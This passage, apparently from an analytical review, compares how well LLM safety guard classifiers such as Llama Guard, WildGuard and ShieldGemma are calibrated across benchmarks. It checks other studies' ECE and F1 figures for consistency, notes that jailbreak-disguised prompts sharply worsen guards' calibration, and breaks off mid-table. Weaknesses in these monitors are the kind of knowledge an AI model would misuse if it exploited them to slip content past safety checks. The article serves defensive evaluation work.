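| Llama Guard 2 | HarmBench prompts | 11.3 | 30.3 | 19.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | SimpleSafetyTests | 1.0 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | HarmBench prompts | 2.1 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Llama Guard missed 13.0% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests but had an ECE of 32.6%. Either at least 19.6 points of that ECE come from underconfidence, or the two figures were calculated from different verdicts.

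If a guard is underconfident by 19.6 points, its average confidence can be at most 80.4%, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If Llama Guard is underconfident on the HarmBench prompts, the same reasoning limits its average confidence there to 81.7%. That is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which includes a diagram for Llama Guard on those prompts and describes the guard as overconfident. There is no published diagram for SimpleSafetyTests.

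The problem also appears in the mixed datasets, where the error rate can be calculated from the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of items of each kind. Across all eleven datasets and three Llama Guards, the ECE exceeds the error rate in 27 of 33 cases. The excess is often only a few points, but it is too large to be due to rounding. It could be real only if these guards gave nearly all their wrong verdicts with near certainty and were noticeably hesitant about many of their right ones.

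A comparison with Lek and colleagues' results suggests a difference in calculation instead. They tested Llama Guard 3 on four of the same datasets and reported its F1, which can also be calculated from the miss and false-alarm rates in the earlier paper.

| Dataset | Error rate, Liu (%) | F1, Liu (%) | F1, Lek (%) | ECE, Liu (%) | ECE, Lek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
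| OpenAI Moderation | 13.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| XSTest | 9.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| BeaverTails | 27.2 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 32.3 | 26.6 |

The F1 scores agree to within one point, so the two teams probably got nearly the same verdicts. The ECEs differ by about six or seven points on every dataset, and in each case only the lower one is within the limit.

The simplest explanation is that Liu and colleagues calculated their ECEs and error rates from different sets of verdicts. They might have taken one set from the text the guard wrote and the other from its token scores, or changed the guard's instructions between the two. The paper describes no separate method for the error rates. Its code is public, so someone could check this by recalculating both figures from a single run. Until then, it is safer to assume that the ECEs for the Llama Guards may be several points too high.

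Overconfidence is still the best explanation for most of the remaining calibration error. A guard that was always completely certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Llama Guard 3 comes close to that on BeaverTails, with an ECE of 26.6% in the later study and an error rate of about 27%. Pinneri and Louizos found almost the same on that dataset, with an ECE of 25.6% and an error rate of 28%.

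Hu's results are within the limit too. Llama Guard 3 was wrong on about 20% of the items and had an ECE of 15.5%, while WildGuard was wrong on 12% and had an ECE of 9.2%. Both ECEs are more than three quarters of the maximum that overconfidence could produce. Aegis was wrong on about 18% of the items, but its ECE was only 7.6%, less than half of the maximum. This fits with the less extreme confidences in its histogram, though the ratio of ECE to this maximum doesn't measure how much of the ECE comes from overconfidence.

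### Underconfidence on harmless prompts

PHTest, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful, provides better evidence of underconfidence. Lek and colleagues report every guard's accuracy and ECE on it. ShieldGemma 27B classified 98.0% of the prompts correctly but had an ECE of 12.1%. NemoGuard classified 80.3% correctly and had an ECE of 30.5%. If each guard's accuracy and ECE come from the same verdicts, underconfidence must account for at least 10.2 points of ShieldGemma 27B's ECE and at least 10.8 points of NemoGuard's.

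On PHTest, eleven of the twelve released guards had an ECE above their error rate, though most exceeded it by less than four points. Such results are more plausible here than for Llama Guard on SimpleSafetyTests. A guard may classify a question about killing a mosquito correctly but with only moderate confidence, because the wording resembles a harmful request.

Granite Guardian 2B was the exception, classifying only 27.9% of the prompts correctly. Because confidence is always at least 50%, its average confidence must have been at least 22 points too high. Its mistakes on PHTest were all false alarms, so guards that flag too much can also be overconfident, not just those that let too much through.

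### How confident are the mistakes?

ECE averages large and small gaps between confidence and accuracy, so Lek and colleagues also measured confident mistakes directly, as the share of all items that a guard misclassified with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful items above harmless ones better than any other guard, but it had a higher ECE and substantially more confident mistakes than the team's own LLaDA-Guard. The strongest of the other conventional guards also did worse than LLaDA-Guard on at least one of the two measures.

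The share of items that a guard misclassifies at over 90% confidence does not separate poor calibration from poor accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated guard makes some confident mistakes. If it gave every verdict with a confidence of 0.95, it would misclassify 5% of the items at over 90% confidence. The share also rises when a guard is less accurate. The measure is still useful to an operator who plans to act automatically on verdicts above 90% confidence, since it gives the proportion of traffic on which that policy would go wrong.

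A smaller test measured how confident the guards were when they were wrong. NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a chatbot reads. Every "unsafe" verdict on it is therefore a false alarm. Granite Guardian gave 20 false alarms, with an average confidence of about 68%. Llama Guard 4 gave three, averaging 90%, and Llama Guard 3 gave one, at 90%. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but if verdicts below 90% confidence went to a human reviewer, most of Granite Guardian's false alarms would have been reviewed.

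Very confident mistakes also show up in negative log-likelihood (NLL). Lek and colleagues reported an NLL of 1.687 for Llama Guard 4, about four times ShieldGemma 9B's 0.404, although the two guards had similar ECEs and Brier scores.

A rough calculation indicates how extreme Llama Guard 4's mistakes must be. If its Brier score of 0.127 came entirely from near-certain mistakes, about 13% of its verdicts would be wrong. Dividing the NLL by that share gives about 13.3 per mistake, which would mean the guard gave the correct verdict a probability of about one in 600,000. The mistakes could also vary, with a few even more extreme and many milder. The exact NLL can also depend on how the software handles probabilities so small that it rounds them to zero.

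Llama Guard 3 shows a milder version of the same pattern. It had a better ECE and Brier score than ShieldGemma 9B or Granite Guardian 5B, but a worse NLL. It seems to make fewer or smaller errors overall, but to assign higher confidence to its worst ones.

### What temperature scaling reveals

Hu applied a correction called temperature scaling to the general-purpose models. It divides the score difference by a constant, the temperature, which researchers choose to minimize the NLL on a set of labelled examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. For example, a temperature of 2 reduces a confidence of 0.98 to 0.88.

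Temperature scaling can also test whether a guard is overconfident by the same factor on all kinds of text. If it is, a temperature fitted on one dataset should improve its calibration on the others. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and applied it to every dataset. Their published averages include XSTest, so the table below separates it from the other six prompt datasets.

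| Guard | XSTest ECE before (%) | XSTest ECE after (%) | Average ECE on the other six before (%) | Average ECE on the other six after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 20.5 | 9.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 23.5 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 18.6 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
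| WildGuard | 5.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

All six guards improved on XSTest. On the other datasets, three improved by less than a point and three got worse by a point or less. Llama Guard's ECE fell by more than half on XSTest, but its average ECE on the other datasets barely changed.

The correction worked better when it was fitted on examples that resembled the test data. Liu and colleagues also fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guards on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, this lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. Llama Guard 2's ECE fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, and Llama Guard 3's from 20.5% to 16.4%. On the responses, the new temperatures lowered all three ECEs by about two to three points, whereas the XSTest temperatures had raised two of them.

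Liu and colleagues interpret the XSTest results as confirming that the guards are overconfident in the same way across datasets. The response results give this some support, since the average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points after the correction for eight of the nine guards. For the ninth, MD-Judge, ECE rose on all four response datasets. This could happen if MD-Judge was not overconfident to begin with and the correction made it underconfident.

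But the results for prompts, and some of those for responses, suggest that overconfidence varies with the data. The same temperature reduced Llama Guard 2's ECE from 24.9% to 14.1% on the HarmBench responses, but only from 29.9% to 29.8% on BeaverTails. The guard may be more overconfident on some text than on other text, or its scores on BeaverTails may be so extreme that a moderate temperature hardly affects them. For example, a score difference of 13 still gives a confidence of more than 99.8% after division by 2. In either case, no single moderate correction would suit both datasets.

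The team tried only temperatures up to 5, which may have limited the improvement. They do not list the temperatures they chose. Hu's temperatures for the six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and five were above 5. These temperatures cut the models' ECEs on held-out items from the same datasets by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, a much larger improvement than the guards showed. It is unclear whether higher temperatures would also have helped the guards.

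Temperature scaling also can't correct a bias towards one verdict, because it reduces confidence in "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts by the same rule. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports ECEs of 6% to 28% for 18 uncorrected guards and includes a more flexible method, Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies the score difference by one fitted number and adds another, so it can make a guard less confident in "safe" verdicts and more confident in "unsafe" ones.

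Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, a different correction that can shift the balance in this way. It divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the guard gives that verdict on a blank input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For Llama Guard 2, it lowered the ECE from 26.5% to 15.0% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 30.3% to 14.8% on the HarmBench prompts, where every item is harmful. On OpenAI Moderation, where more than two thirds of the items are harmless, it raised the ECE from 13.7% to 39.4%. Part of each change comes from flipped verdicts, because this method, unlike temperature scaling, can turn "safe" into "unsafe". An operator would therefore need labelled examples from their own traffic to know whether shifting a guard towards "unsafe" would help.

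## How can a guard have a high F1 and poor calibration?

F1 depends only on a guard's verdicts, while expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far its confidence is from its accuracy. If nine in ten of a guard's verdicts are right, its F1 is the same whether its confidence is always 0.55, 0.90 or 0.999, but only 0.90 matches its accuracy. A guard can also have a low F1 and a low ECE, as ShieldGemma 27B did on one dataset, with an F1 of 30% and an ECE of 4%.

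### Verdicts, order and values

F1 depends on three counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful items that the guard flags, FP the number of harmless items it flags, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. These counts depend only on which side of the threshold each score falls. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful item given a 0.51 probability of being unsafe counts the same as one given 0.99.

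AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, while ECE depends on their values. Halving all of a guard's probabilities would leave its AUPRC unchanged, but no score would exceed 0.5, so its F1 at that threshold would fall to zero.

Suppose three guards classify the same 200 texts, half of them harmful. All three flag the same 90 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones, but each guard gives all its verdicts a single confidence score, which differs from guard to guard.

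| Guard | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 0.999 | 90 | 90 | 9.9 |
| C | 0.55 | 90 | 90 | 35 |

The AUPRC is also the same for all three, because each guard scores the same 100 texts above the other 100.

Temperature scaling can change a real guard's calibration without changing its F1. Liu and colleagues used it to lower Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8% on responses to jailbreak prompts. The guard's F1 and AUPRC stayed the same because scaling changed neither its verdicts nor the order in which it ranked the texts.

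A guard can have a perfect F1 and still have some calibration error. On 62 responses from the chatbot Qwen, the HarmBench-Llama classifier had an F1 of 100% and an ECE of 6.4%. Every verdict was right, so the whole error was underconfidence, and the classifier's average confidence must have been about 93.6%.

### WildGuard on jailbreak prompts

The most striking case in Liu and colleagues' paper is WildGuard, which had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9% on 602 HarmBench prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt the guard's reliability, but the two figures are hard to reconcile.

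All the prompts appear to be harmful. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that the set was drawn from chatbots' answers to a range of attacks. Each attack is meant to elicit a specific harmful behaviour, and the simplest just asks for it. People labelled the answers, some of which were harmless because the attack had failed.

A set without harmless prompts can't produce false alarms, so F1 depends only on recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches:

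F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

An F1 of 92.8% therefore means a recall of 86.6% and an error rate of 13.4%. At the same F1, the error rate couldn't be higher even if some of the prompts were harmless, because for any mix of prompts it is at most 2(1 − F1) / (2 − F1), which is 13.4% here.

Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points would have to come from underconfidence. WildGuard's average confidence on these prompts could then be at most 78.5%. If the whole ECE came from underconfidence, the average would be about 52%, close to a coin toss. Liu and colleagues suggest in an appendix that jailbreak prompts make guards uncertain rather than overconfident.

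But the results with contextual calibration don't fit this explanation. On a blank prompt, WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so dividing by the blank-prompt probabilities multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt that WildGuard had only just flagged, at 0.50, would move to 0.995. Its predictions for the 86.6% of prompts it had caught would all be correct and nearly certain, adding less than half a point to the ECE. The other 13.4% could add at most 13.4 points, so the corrected ECE should be no more than about 14%. The published figure is 26.2%.

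The F1 and the ECE probably come from different sets of verdicts, as the Llama Guards' figures seem to. A guard that confidently missed about a third of the prompts could easily have an ECE of 34.9%, but its F1 would be about 79%. Extreme scores would also explain why temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 34.3%. It isn't clear which of the two original figures is wrong, so this case is weak evidence that a guard can have both an F1 above 90% and such a large calibration error.

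### High F1 or AUPRC with poor calibration

Lek and colleagues' results include less dramatic but more convincing examples. On SafeRLHF, Qwen3Guard 8B and Granite Guardian 2B had almost the same F1, 89.7% and 89.1%, but Qwen3Guard's ECE was 11.4%, about twice Granite Guardian's 5.4%.

Qwen3Guard 8B also had the best average AUPRC of all the models tested, 94.06%, but its average ECE of 13.84% was only the seventh lowest among the twelve released guards. The ECE average includes PHTest, while the AUPRC average leaves it out because precision and recall mean little on a set with no harmful prompts. Without PHTest, Qwen3Guard's average ECE would be 12.2%.

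The results on OpenAI Moderation suggest how a guard can rank texts well but give them inaccurate probabilities.

| Guard | AUPRC (%) | F1 (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.2 | 68.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 79.1 | 7.1 |

The two guards ranked the texts about equally well, but Qwen3Guard's ECE was nearly four times as high. If this ECE is all overconfidence, Qwen3Guard was wrong on at least 26.9% of the texts. Given its F1, it would then have caught at least 94% of the harmful texts and flagged at least 36% of the harmless ones. For comparison, Llama Guard 3 caught 79% and flagged 9% in Liu and colleagues' test.

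So Qwen3Guard's probabilities of "unsafe" were probably too high for this dataset's labels. Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which would raise them because it treats borderline text as unsafe. An operator could probably improve the model's F1 by raising the threshold, but this would not make the probabilities more accurate.

### Low F1 with good calibration

ShieldGemma 27B had an F1 of 30.2% on ToxicChat and 28.5% on BeaverTails. Its ECE was only 4.2% on ToxicChat, but 35.5% on BeaverTails.

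The difference is largely due to how common harmful text is in each dataset. Only 362 of ToxicChat's 2,853 messages are harmful. If ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, its F1 means it caught only about 64 of the 362. It would still have been right about 90% of the time, because passing a harmless message counts towards accuracy but not towards F1. With an average confidence near 0.90, it could easily have a low ECE.

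About 55% of BeaverTails is harmful, so ShieldGemma's F1 of 28.5% on that dataset means at least 46% of its verdicts were wrong. To be well calibrated, it would have needed an average confidence of 0.54 or less.

A guard can even have an ECE of zero without detecting any harmful messages. Suppose it gave every ToxicChat message a 12.7% probability of being unsafe, which is the share of messages that are harmful. It would label every message safe with 87.3% confidence and be right 87.3% of the time, so its ECE and F1 would both be zero.

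### When harm is rare

A guard can have a high F1 and a low ECE and still be poorly calibrated on the verdicts that matter most. Suppose a guard judges 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.99. It flags 90 of the harmful texts and 10 harmless ones. Its F1 is 90%, and its accuracy is 98%, so its ECE is only 1%. But only 90% of the texts it flags are harmful, so its confidence in those verdicts is 9 percentage points too high.

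| Verdict | Number | Right | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 900 | 890 | 98.9 | 99 | 0.1 |
| "Unsafe" | 100 | 90 | 90.0 | 99 | 9.0 |

An operator who automatically blocks everything flagged with 0.99 confidence would expect one in every 100 blocks to be wrong, but ten would be. This barely raises the ECE because nine tenths of the verdicts are "safe".

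The ECE would look even better if harmful texts were rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were harmful and the guard's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would catch 9 harmful texts and flag 11 harmless ones. The ECE would fall to 0.2%, even though only 45% of the "unsafe" verdicts would be right. F1 would fall to 60%, which would at least indicate a problem.

On ToxicChat, the error rates that Liu and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 imply about 306 "unsafe" verdicts, of which 181 (59%) were right, compared with 93% of its "safe" verdicts. If the average confidence of the "unsafe" verdicts were 0.90, it would be 31 points too high. But these verdicts make up only 11% of the total, so the gap would add about 3 points to the ECE.

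On the WildGuardMix prompts, by contrast, the same guard's "unsafe" verdicts were more reliable than its "safe" ones. Harmful prompts make up 44% of that dataset and 13% of ToxicChat. An operator who doesn't know how common harmful prompts are in their own traffic therefore can't tell whether automatic blocking or automatic approval is safer.

### Calibration by verdict and by true class

One way to reveal this problem is to calculate ECE separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. In the example with 100 harmful texts, ECE is 0.1% for "safe" verdicts and 9% for "unsafe" ones.

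Calculating ECE separately for "unsafe" and "safe" verdicts also reveals errors that cancel out in the overall ECE. Suppose a guard gives 100 "unsafe" verdicts, of which 80 are right, and 100 "safe" verdicts, all of which are right. If its confidence is always 0.90, its overall ECE is zero because 90% of its verdicts are right. But the ECE for each type of verdict is 10%, because the guard is overconfident in its "unsafe" verdicts and underconfident in its "safe" ones.

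Hu instead groups the texts by their true class, harmful or harmless. This shows where a model's mistakes are, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of calibration. Suppose a guard gives 100 texts a 0.90 probability of being unsafe, and exactly 90 of them are harmful. Its probabilities are well calibrated, but the ECE is 10% for the harmful texts, because it classifies all of them correctly, and 90% for the harmless texts, because it classifies all of them incorrectly.

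The high class-specific ECEs that Hu found for some general-purpose models therefore partly reflect whether those models tend to flag harmless text or miss harmful text. Separating ECE by the guard's verdict is more useful to an operator, who knows the verdict but not whether the text is really harmful.

None of the three main studies reports released guards' ECE separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Hu has published the verdict and confidence for every item, including those the four guards judged, so others could calculate it if there are enough verdicts of each kind. With only 100 "unsafe" verdicts, an observed accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

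### Can confidence identify the mistakes?

An operator who can review only some verdicts needs the mistakes to be concentrated among the least confident ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A guard with the same confidence in every verdict can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check. Another guard might have a confidence of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. It would be badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a reviewer who started with the least confident verdicts would see every mistake before any correct verdict.

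Hu measured this ability with risk-coverage curves. Coverage is the share of verdicts that take effect automatically, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve, or AURC, is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AURC would roughly equal the overall error rate.

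The table compares the two, using error rates calculated from Hu's false-alarm and miss rates.

| Model | Error rate (%) | ECE (%) | AURC (%) | AURC ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 17.7 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.7 | 15.5 | 9.4 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.0 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 0.64 |
| General-purpose models (mean of six) | 25.6 | 20.5 | 14.0 | 0.55 |

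Aegis had the lowest ECE, but WildGuard had the lowest AURC. WildGuard's advantage seems to come from making fewer mistakes rather than from being better at identifying them. Aegis and Llama Guard 3 had better AURCs relative to their error rates. The two were about equal on this measure, even though Llama Guard 3's ECE was twice as high. ShieldGemma had the worst ECE and AURC of the four guards, and its AURC was also worse than the average for general-purpose models.

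The last column is only a rough guide, because even a perfect ordering leaves some risk at high coverage. But adjusting for the lowest AURC possible at each error rate doesn't change how the models rank.

The difference between calibration and error ranking is clearer in the general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had almost the same ECE, 12.6% and 12.7%. When Hu kept only the more confident half of the verdicts, Qwen's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. If an operator using OLMo sent the less confident half of texts to reviewers, about a quarter of the remaining automatic verdicts would still be wrong.

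A better-calibrated measure of confidence can also be worse at ranking correct verdicts above mistakes. The confidence that Hu's general-purpose models stated as a number was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but it had a higher (worse) AURC for all six. For OLMo, the stated numbers lowered the ECE from 12.7% to 4.0% but raised the AURC from 24.6% to 30.5%. One likely reason is that a scale from 1 to 10 gives many verdicts the same confidence, so those verdicts can't be ranked against each other.

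*CorrectGuard* (2026) tests whether a second model can estimate how likely each of a guard's verdicts is to be right, which would help operators who can see the verdicts but not the guard's probabilities. For Qwen3Guard 8B, estimates from Microsoft's Phi-4 had an ECE of 21.6%, but a correct verdict still received a higher estimate than an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such estimates could help an operator decide which verdicts to review first, but not how many mistakes to expect among the rest.

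## Is calibration worse for prompts or for responses?

On ordinary benchmarks, neither prompt classification nor response classification is consistently worse calibrated. Some guards have a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts and others on responses, and changing the datasets can reverse the result. However, on a dataset that included many jailbreak prompts, all six guards that Liu and colleagues tested on both tasks had much higher ECEs on the prompts than on the responses to them. Other experiments show that the prompt often influences a guard's classification of a response, even when the response is harmless.

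### Averages on ordinary benchmarks

Only guards that classify both prompts and responses can be compared fairly, which excludes MD-Judge and the two HarmBench classifiers. Hu's published ECEs can't be used for this comparison because each one averages over both prompt and response datasets. The table gives the average ECEs of the remaining six guards in Liu and colleagues' study. The middle column leaves out SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, the two sets in which every item is harmful.

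| Guard | Prompts, all seven sets (%) | Prompts, five mixed sets (%) | Responses, four sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Mean | 21.1 | 18.8 | 22.4 |

With all seven prompt sets included, the answer varies by guard. Llama Guard 3 had a lower ECE on prompts, by 7.9 points, while the first Llama Guard had a lower ECE on responses, by 5.8 points. Llama Guard 2 did about equally well on both. Without the two all-harmful sets, which total only 339 prompts, all six guards had a lower ECE on prompts, though WildGuard's advantage was under one point.

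### The same exchanges judged twice

WildGuardMix allows a closer comparison, because people labelled both the prompt and the response in each of its 1,725 exchanges. Four of the six guards had a lower ECE on the responses than on the prompts. The drop was largest for the three Llama Guards, whose ECE was roughly half as high on the responses.

However, 44% of the prompts are harmful, but only 17% of the responses are. The Llama Guards' mistakes are mostly failures to flag harmful text, so they make fewer mistakes when there is less of it. The next table uses the miss and false-alarm rates that Liu and colleagues report to show the size of this effect. The last column gives the error rate each guard would have on responses if 44% of them were harmful.

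| Guard | ECE, prompts (%) | ECE, responses (%) | Error rate, prompts (%) | Error rate, responses (%) | Error rate, responses, if 44% were harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 14.2 | 28.0 | 11.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 12.8 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 17.5 |

Llama Guard missed a slightly larger share of harmful responses (67.3%) than of harmful prompts (60.9%). Its error rate was still lower on responses (11.8%) than on prompts (28.0%), because only 285 responses were harmful, compared with 754 prompts. If the share of harmful text had been the same in both sets, all three guards would have made mistakes about as often on responses as on prompts. They give most of their verdicts with high confidence, so their ECEs tend to follow their error rates, and most of their apparent calibration advantage on responses would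 probably disappear too.

Aegis-Guard-Defensive's ECE changed in the opposite direction, rising from 8.0% on the prompts to 29.3% on the responses. This guard labels doubtful text unsafe, which leads to more false alarms when five sixths of the texts are harmless. That would explain the increase, although Liu and colleagues don't report its false-alarm rate.

### Twelve guards on six datasets

Lek and colleagues report ECEs for each dataset, so their results can also be split by task. The averages below cover three prompt sets (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest) and three response sets (SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest-Response). They leave out PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts. The last two columns show the most closely related pair, XSTest and XSTest-Response, which contains chatbots' answers to XSTest prompts.

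| Guard | Prompts, average ECE (%) | Responses, average ECE (%) | XSTest (%) | XSTest-Response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 13.5 | 13.9 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 10.7 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 29.6 | 8.8 | 22.8 | 3.3 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.3 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
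| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 18.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 15.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 15.4 | 28.6 | 15.7 | 8.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 7.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 10.4 | 23.0 | 20.8 | 4.2 |

Seven guards, including WildGuard, had a clearly lower average calibration error on responses than on prompts. Llama Guard 3 and the three ShieldGemma models were better calibrated on prompts, and Llama Guard 4 did about equally well on both. WildGuard's result contradicts the earlier study, in which it was better calibrated on prompts.

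Each average covers only three datasets, so a single dataset can determine whether the prompt or response average is higher. Without BeaverTails, the response averages would fall to 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 7.3% for Llama Guard 4, both lower than their prompt averages. ShieldGemma would still do worse on responses. Without the OpenAI Moderation dataset, the prompt averages would fall to 5.6% for WildGuard and 7.7% for NemoGuard, both lower than their response averages.

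It is also debatable whether OpenAI Moderation is a set of prompts. According to *ShieldGemma*, its texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and resemble neither users' messages nor chatbots' answers. Google's team therefore presented each text to its guard as a response to an empty prompt. Two other studies count the same texts as prompts. WildGuard's ECE on them was 33.8% in Liu and colleagues' study and 20.6% in Lek and colleagues' study. In both studies, this was its highest ECE on any prompt set that mixes harmful and harmless items.

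The clearest result comes from XSTest and XSTest-Response, where all twelve guards had a lower ECE on responses (mean 3.8%) than on prompts (mean 12.0%). XSTest's safe prompts imitate the wording of unsafe ones, so a guard has to infer the user's intent, while a response usually shows more plainly whether the chatbot gave harmful help. But the responses may also include a smaller share of harmful items than the prompts, which would lower the ECE of any guard that tends to miss harmful items.

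### Jailbreak prompts

The tasks differ most on the 602 HarmBench exchanges, where many prompts use jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues also tested nearly the same set of responses (596) after replacing each jailbreak prompt with the plain request behind it.

| Guard | ECE on the prompts (%) | ECE on responses, shown with the original prompt (%) | ECE on responses, shown with the plain request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
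| Llama Guard | 69.3 | 30.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.6 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 40.4 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 54.4 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| WildGuard | 34.9 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Mean | 50.8 | 20.5 | 22.0 |

Every guard's ECE was at least 18 points higher on the prompts than on the responses. The paper's averages are 54.0% for prompts and 20.3% for responses, but they cover different guards. The prompt average leaves out WildGuard, and the response average includes three guards that judge only responses. Averaged over the same six guards, ECE is still higher on prompts, at about 50.8% compared with 20.5% on responses.

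Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. Another possible reason is that all of the prompts appear to be harmful, compared with about 45% of the responses. A guard that called everything safe with complete confidence would have an ECE of 100% on the prompts but about 45% on the responses.

The results on plain harmful requests help separate these explanations. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on HarmBench's 239 undisguised prompts, all of them harmful, compared with 46.2% on the jailbreak set. Llama Guard 2's ECE rose from 30.3% to 59.6%. The share of harmful prompts can't explain these increases, so the disguise probably does. WildGuard's ECE also rose, from 6.3% to 34.9%, although the second figure is hard to reconcile with its F1. The first Llama Guard and the two Aegis guards were already poorly calibrated on the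 plain requests, with ECEs of 50% to 68%, and jailbreaks barely changed or lowered them. The two sets contain different requests, so small changes in ECE mean little.

Liu and colleagues divided the jailbreak set by length to check whether long prompts explained the guards' poor calibration. The first Llama Guard's ECE was 68.4% on the shortest prompts (under 200 units of length), 76.5% on the middle group and 66.2% on the longest (500 or more). They conclude that the disguise matters rather than the length. The first Llama Guard's results fit that conclusion, but Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 49.6% on the shortest prompts to 33.4% on the longest, so length may still matter even though long prompts don't explain the poor calibration.

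A guard's calibration on responses depends partly on the prompts that come with them. Replacing the jailbreak prompt with the plain request barely changed the average ECE on responses, but it changed some guards' ECE considerably. Llama Guard's ECE fell by 7.6 points, Llama Guard 3's rose by 6.4 points, and the HarmBench-Llama classifier's changed the most, falling from 27.1% to 15.1%.

Prompt and response classification also seem to need different corrections. Contextual calibration, which adjusts a guard's probabilities using its output on a blank input, lowered the average ECE on ordinary prompts for five of the six guards but raised it on responses for seven of nine. Temperature scaling worked better for most guards on responses. On the jailbreak set, contextual calibration lowered the six guards' mean ECE from 50.8% to 43.9% on prompts but left it almost unchanged on responses. Temperature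 scaling lowered it only to 49.1% on prompts, but from 20.5% to 16.9% on responses.

Contextual calibration does well on prompts partly because some of the datasets contain only harmful prompts, where a shift towards "unsafe" helps. On the five datasets that mix harmful and safe prompts, it raised Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 20.7% to 22.0% and Llama Guard 3's from 19.2% to 19.9%.

### Does the verdict on a response depend on the response?

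A guard needs the prompt to judge some responses. "Yes, that would work" may be harmless after a question about baking and harmful after one about poison. But a guard that relies too heavily on the prompt will flag harmless answers, such as refusals, because the user asked for something harmful.

Liu and colleagues tested this by taking 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, replacing every response with a single space, and asking the three Llama Guards to judge the response. They also tried a blank prompt with a blank response.

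| Guard | P(safe), blank prompt (%) | Average P(safe), harmless prompts (%) | Average P(safe), harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
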